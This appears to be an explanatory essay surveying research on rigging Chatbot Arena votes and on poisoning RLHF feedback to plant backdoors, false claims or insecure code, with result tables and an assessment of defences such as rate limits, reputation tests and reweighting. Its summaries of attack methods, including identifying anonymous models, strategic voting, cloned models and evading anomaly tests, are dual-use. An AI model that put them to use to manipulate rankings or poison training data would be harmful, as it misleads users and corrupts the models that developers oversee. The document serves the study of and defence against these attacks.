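Companies have a reason to manipulate votes, since a high leaderboard rank is good publicity. Because Chatbot Arena's matchups are anonymous, a manipulator first has to work out which model wrote each answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models they tested. They then used past votes to simulate a manipulator who votes only when the favoured model appears.

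Voting only in matchups that include the favoured model is inefficient, because Chatbot Arena has well over a hundred models and each appears in only about 1.5% of matchups. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulates someone who votes strategically on every matchup. This works because the Bradley–Terry scores all depend on one another, so lowering a rival's score in a matchup without the favoured model can still help that model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient way to choose such votes and tests it on a smaller dataset.

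| Study | Existing votes | What the manipulator did | Effect on the favoured model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 696 votes, from 45,000 matchups | Second place to first |
| Huang and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 3,127 votes, from 206,000 matchups | Fifth place to first |
| Min and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 20,000 matchups, voting only on the favoured model | Up about 4 places on average |
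| Min and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 20,000 matchups, voting on all of them | Up about 10 places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues | About 100,000 | Up to 2,000 votes | Up 2–3 places for many models |
| Fleisig and colleagues | About 100,000 | Up to 10,000 votes | Up as many as 20 places |

Of the two 2025 papers, Huang and colleagues' is known for claiming that about a thousand votes can change the ranking, and Min and colleagues' for claiming that only hundreds can. These figures aren't comparable, because Huang and colleagues leave out the matchups in which the manipulator didn't vote, which were the great majority, while Min and colleagues count every matchup. Min and colleagues' gains of about 10 places also took 20,000 votes, and were mostly in the lower half of the table, where models are easier to move. Huang and colleagues, for example, needed only 381 votes to lift the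 last-placed model by four places.

These results all come from simulations. Fleisig and colleagues didn't try to move models on the live site, for ethical reasons, and their main results assume that the manipulator can identify the models. When Min and colleagues made the models unidentifiable in half the matchups, their best strategies gained only 4 to 6 places. However, adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the gains by only about one place.

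Larger leaderboards are also harder to manipulate. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes a manipulator needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of existing votes. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so a gain that took 2,000 votes in their dataset would take about 100,000 there. Arena's coding and search leaderboards are closer in size to that dataset, so they are much easier to manipulate.

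A manipulator can raise a model's rank while judging every answer honestly, by asking only questthat suit the model, such as questions in a language it handles unusually well. In the simulations, this raised models by up to 15 places, and as few as 500 extra votes had some effect. A developer could also enter models to change how others rank. Ten copies of a well-chosen model raised a different model by up to 15 places, for the same reason that a near-copy changed the winner in the short-story example. Copies and chosen questions together raised one model by 45 places.

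Unlike these attacks, the selective testing that *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised needs no false votes or fake accounts. A developer privately tests many variants and releases the one voters liked best. Fleisig and colleagues note that the paper also objected to developers' unequal access to data, to the site showing some models more often than others, and to models disappearing from the ranking without notice. LMArena disputes the criticism and treats privately tested models' scores as preliminary at first. Better security wouldn't settle this dispute, because the site permits private testing, but publishing the scores of all the variants would do more to address it.

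The vote-manipulation research led to better security. Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on activity, a way to detect suspicious users and a filter to remove answers that named a model. By January 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. Fleisig and colleagues know of no protections against the tactical use of copies or questions.

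In the January 2025 paper, Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. Some attempts may have gone unnoticed, and Chatbot Arena had not yet become a business worth billions of dollars.

### Planting a behaviour in a model

Besides misleading a leaderboard's readers, false votes can change a model itself if they enter its training set, which is called data poisoning. Researchers began to test this on RLHF soon after ChatGPT came out. In 2023, for example, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr studied how poisoned feedback could plant a backdoor, a hidden cue that makes a model drop its safety training. Much of this early work assumed an attacker who could write the answers in the dataset as well as label them. Other studies let the attacker change only which answer was marked as better, which is closer to what a malicious rater could do.

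Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, worked out how few labels such a rater would have to change. They mostly studied a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. Many sets of false labels can then produce the same reward model, so an attacker can look for the smallest set. If length is the only feature, then in their idealised model, reversing one choice between answers that differ by 10 units of length has the same effect as reversing ten choices between answers that differ by 1 unit.

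Adding features to the model never makes the attack easier, and often makes it harder, because fewer sets of labels then have the same effect. The calculation assumes that the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset, which an ordinary rater can't. Since developers have that access, they could use the same mathematics to find the most influential comparisons and have several trusted people check them.

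In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with much less access, an ordinary chatbot user who can write messages and give replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Because such a user can't write the replies, they have to get the model to state a false claim some of the time, then reward it for doing so. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset. They used KTO, the method for single ratings that Williams and colleagues used with simulated users.

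| What the attacker tried to plant | Chosen in a two-option test, before | Chosen in a two-option test, after | In free text, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | 5% | 51–65% | Little effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Little effect |
| Insecure code | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

People seldom give a chatbot two statements and ask which is true, so the two-option results are less alarming than they look. When the researchers asked open questions, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, even when they poisoned 40% of 5,000 examples. In a larger preliminary test, they poisoned half of 10,000 examples, and false claims appeared in 16% of the answers.

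The code result is more worrying because it appeared in ordinary programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model's existing behaviour more frequent is easier than replacing what it has learned with a new claim. The model's original training data presumably included plenty of insecure code, so 200 ratings only had to make such code more common in its output.

They also argue that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, because ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects and don't counteract the poisoned ones. In one test, the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time after they mixed in 10,000 ordinary examples. The current version of the paper implies that the test used about 100 poisoned examples, but an earlier version gives 1,000. The poisoned share could therefore have been 1% or 9%, and the result is much more worrying if it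 was 1%.

The attack was much weaker with DPO. The model chose the false claim in 11% of two-option tests and stated it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the results with KTO, but it is far below 51–65%. The training method may therefore matter more than they suggest.

Commercial training also differs from the experiment. The researchers built the rating logs themselves and trained on them without filtering. A company may remove duplicate or suspicious conversations and combine users' ratings with other signals, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. It probably also has far more than 10,000 honest ratings. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test companies' private safeguards. They contacted major providers about the weakness.

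None of these studies documents a real attack on a commercial model. The GPT-4o update shows that users' ratings are used to train a widely used chatbot and may help change its behaviour. But OpenAI attributed that episode to its own training changes, and the users were not trying to alter the model.

### What the defences cost sincere minorities

Most defences make an attack more expensive. Huang and colleagues divide the cost into three parts:

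total cost = accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of identifying the models

Without any protection, the whole attack would cost an estimated $440, nearly all of it for software to identify the models. If each account could take part in only 50 matchups, the 45,000 needed to move a model from second place to first would require 900 accounts. Rejecting repeated questions would add about $2.20 per matchup, or $99,000 in total. It wouldn't stop a developer that can easily recognise its own model's answers.

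A limit on activity also affects honest people. Huang and colleagues suggest setting it at a level such as the median user's activity, which about half of ordinary users would exceed. Small groups could lose the most data. If ten speakers of a rare language cast 500 votes each, a limit of 50 would cut their 5,000 votes to 500, and the site may have no other speakers to supply the missing votes.

Account reputation is harder on people with minority preferences, because developers usually judge an account by whether it agrees with other users. Huang and colleagues propose a test that assumes honest users have similar preferences. It calculates how likely a typical user would be to cast a person's votes, and flags the person if votes that unusual would occur less than 1% of the time.

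Suppose someone votes on 20 matchups in which 70% of people prefer the favourite. A typical user would choose the favourite about 14 times. Someone with the opposite tastes, who sincerely prefers the underdog 70% of the time, would choose the favourite about 6 times. A typical user has only about a 0.03% chance of choosing the favourite so rarely, so the test would flag the sincere dissenter. A manipulator can evade the test by copying the public ranking in matchups that don't involve the favoured model. Huang and colleagues could catch such a manipulator by adding random errors to the published scores, but this would make the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

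Min and colleagues tested a filter that removes individual votes rather than voters. It discards a vote for the underdog if past results give the favourite more than a set chance of winning. With the threshold at 70%, their best manipulation strategies still gained 6 or 7 places in the ranking, down from about 10. The filter would also remove sincere votes. If 100 new voters sincerely split 75 to 25 for the favourite, it would delete all 25 minority votes and leave a unanimous result. A model trained on the filtered data would learn that nobody holds the minority view.

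A rule aimed at a manipulator who abstains whenever the favoured model is missing worked better. Suspending anyone who made the same choice 100 times in a row removed about 80% of that manipulator's gain. This rule is much less likely to affect people with unusual tastes, but a manipulator can avoid it by varying their choices.

A developer can also limit each person's total influence, whatever their opinions. If each account could contribute at most 10 ratings to a training set, the 200 poisoned ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* would require 20 accounts. The limit would be useful even without an attacker, because a few busy contributors can dominate a dataset, as happened with WebGPT. For it to work, the developer has to know that each account belongs to a different person, and it has the same drawback as a rate limit when only a few people represent a group.

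Other defences change how votes are combined. Fleisig and colleagues tested a version of the Bradley–Terry method that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. The largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, although the average gain rose slightly. Some evidence from real elections suggests that this kind of rule helps. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count, and researchers have documented strategic voting and nominations there. Nauru gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point and so on, and the same tactics seem far less effective there.

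The drawback is that a specialised model may rank low because few people need it. With the setting that Fleisig and colleagues recommend, a win by the 50th-ranked model counts only about a quarter as much as a win by the top-ranked one. If the 50th-ranked model is excellent in a rare language, votes for it from speakers of that language would have little effect.

Giving each group of questions equal weight would help those speakers. It would also stop a manipulator from flooding the site with one kind of question, but it would make small groups attractive targets. Twenty votes in a rare language are ordinarily 0.02% of 100,000 votes. If the site weighted 40 languages equally, those 20 votes would have 2.5% of the influence, and a manipulator could outnumber them with 21 more.

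Provenance records, which show the account and conversation each rating came from, let a developer remove poisoned ratings after an attack and retrain from an earlier version of the model. The developer doesn't have to judge whose tastes are normal, but it must keep records of conversations that people may want to be private.

Tests before release are fairer to minorities in one respect, because they judge the model's behaviour and leave people's votes alone. But general tests aren't enough. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the poisoned models did about as well as before on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. A developer can scan generated code for known security faults, but can't prepare a question about every false claim someone might plant. Comparing the new model's answers with the previous version's on a wide range of questions would catch some of these claims.

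Such tests work best when developers can check the votes against other evidence. They can check whether code is insecure or a news story is false, however many people like it, but they have no such check for matters of taste. If 100 accounts consistently prefer blunt criticism, the votes could be identical whether the accounts belong to 100 people who like bluntness or to one person. To tell the difference, a developer would have to investigate the accounts, for example by interviewing a random sample of the people behind them.
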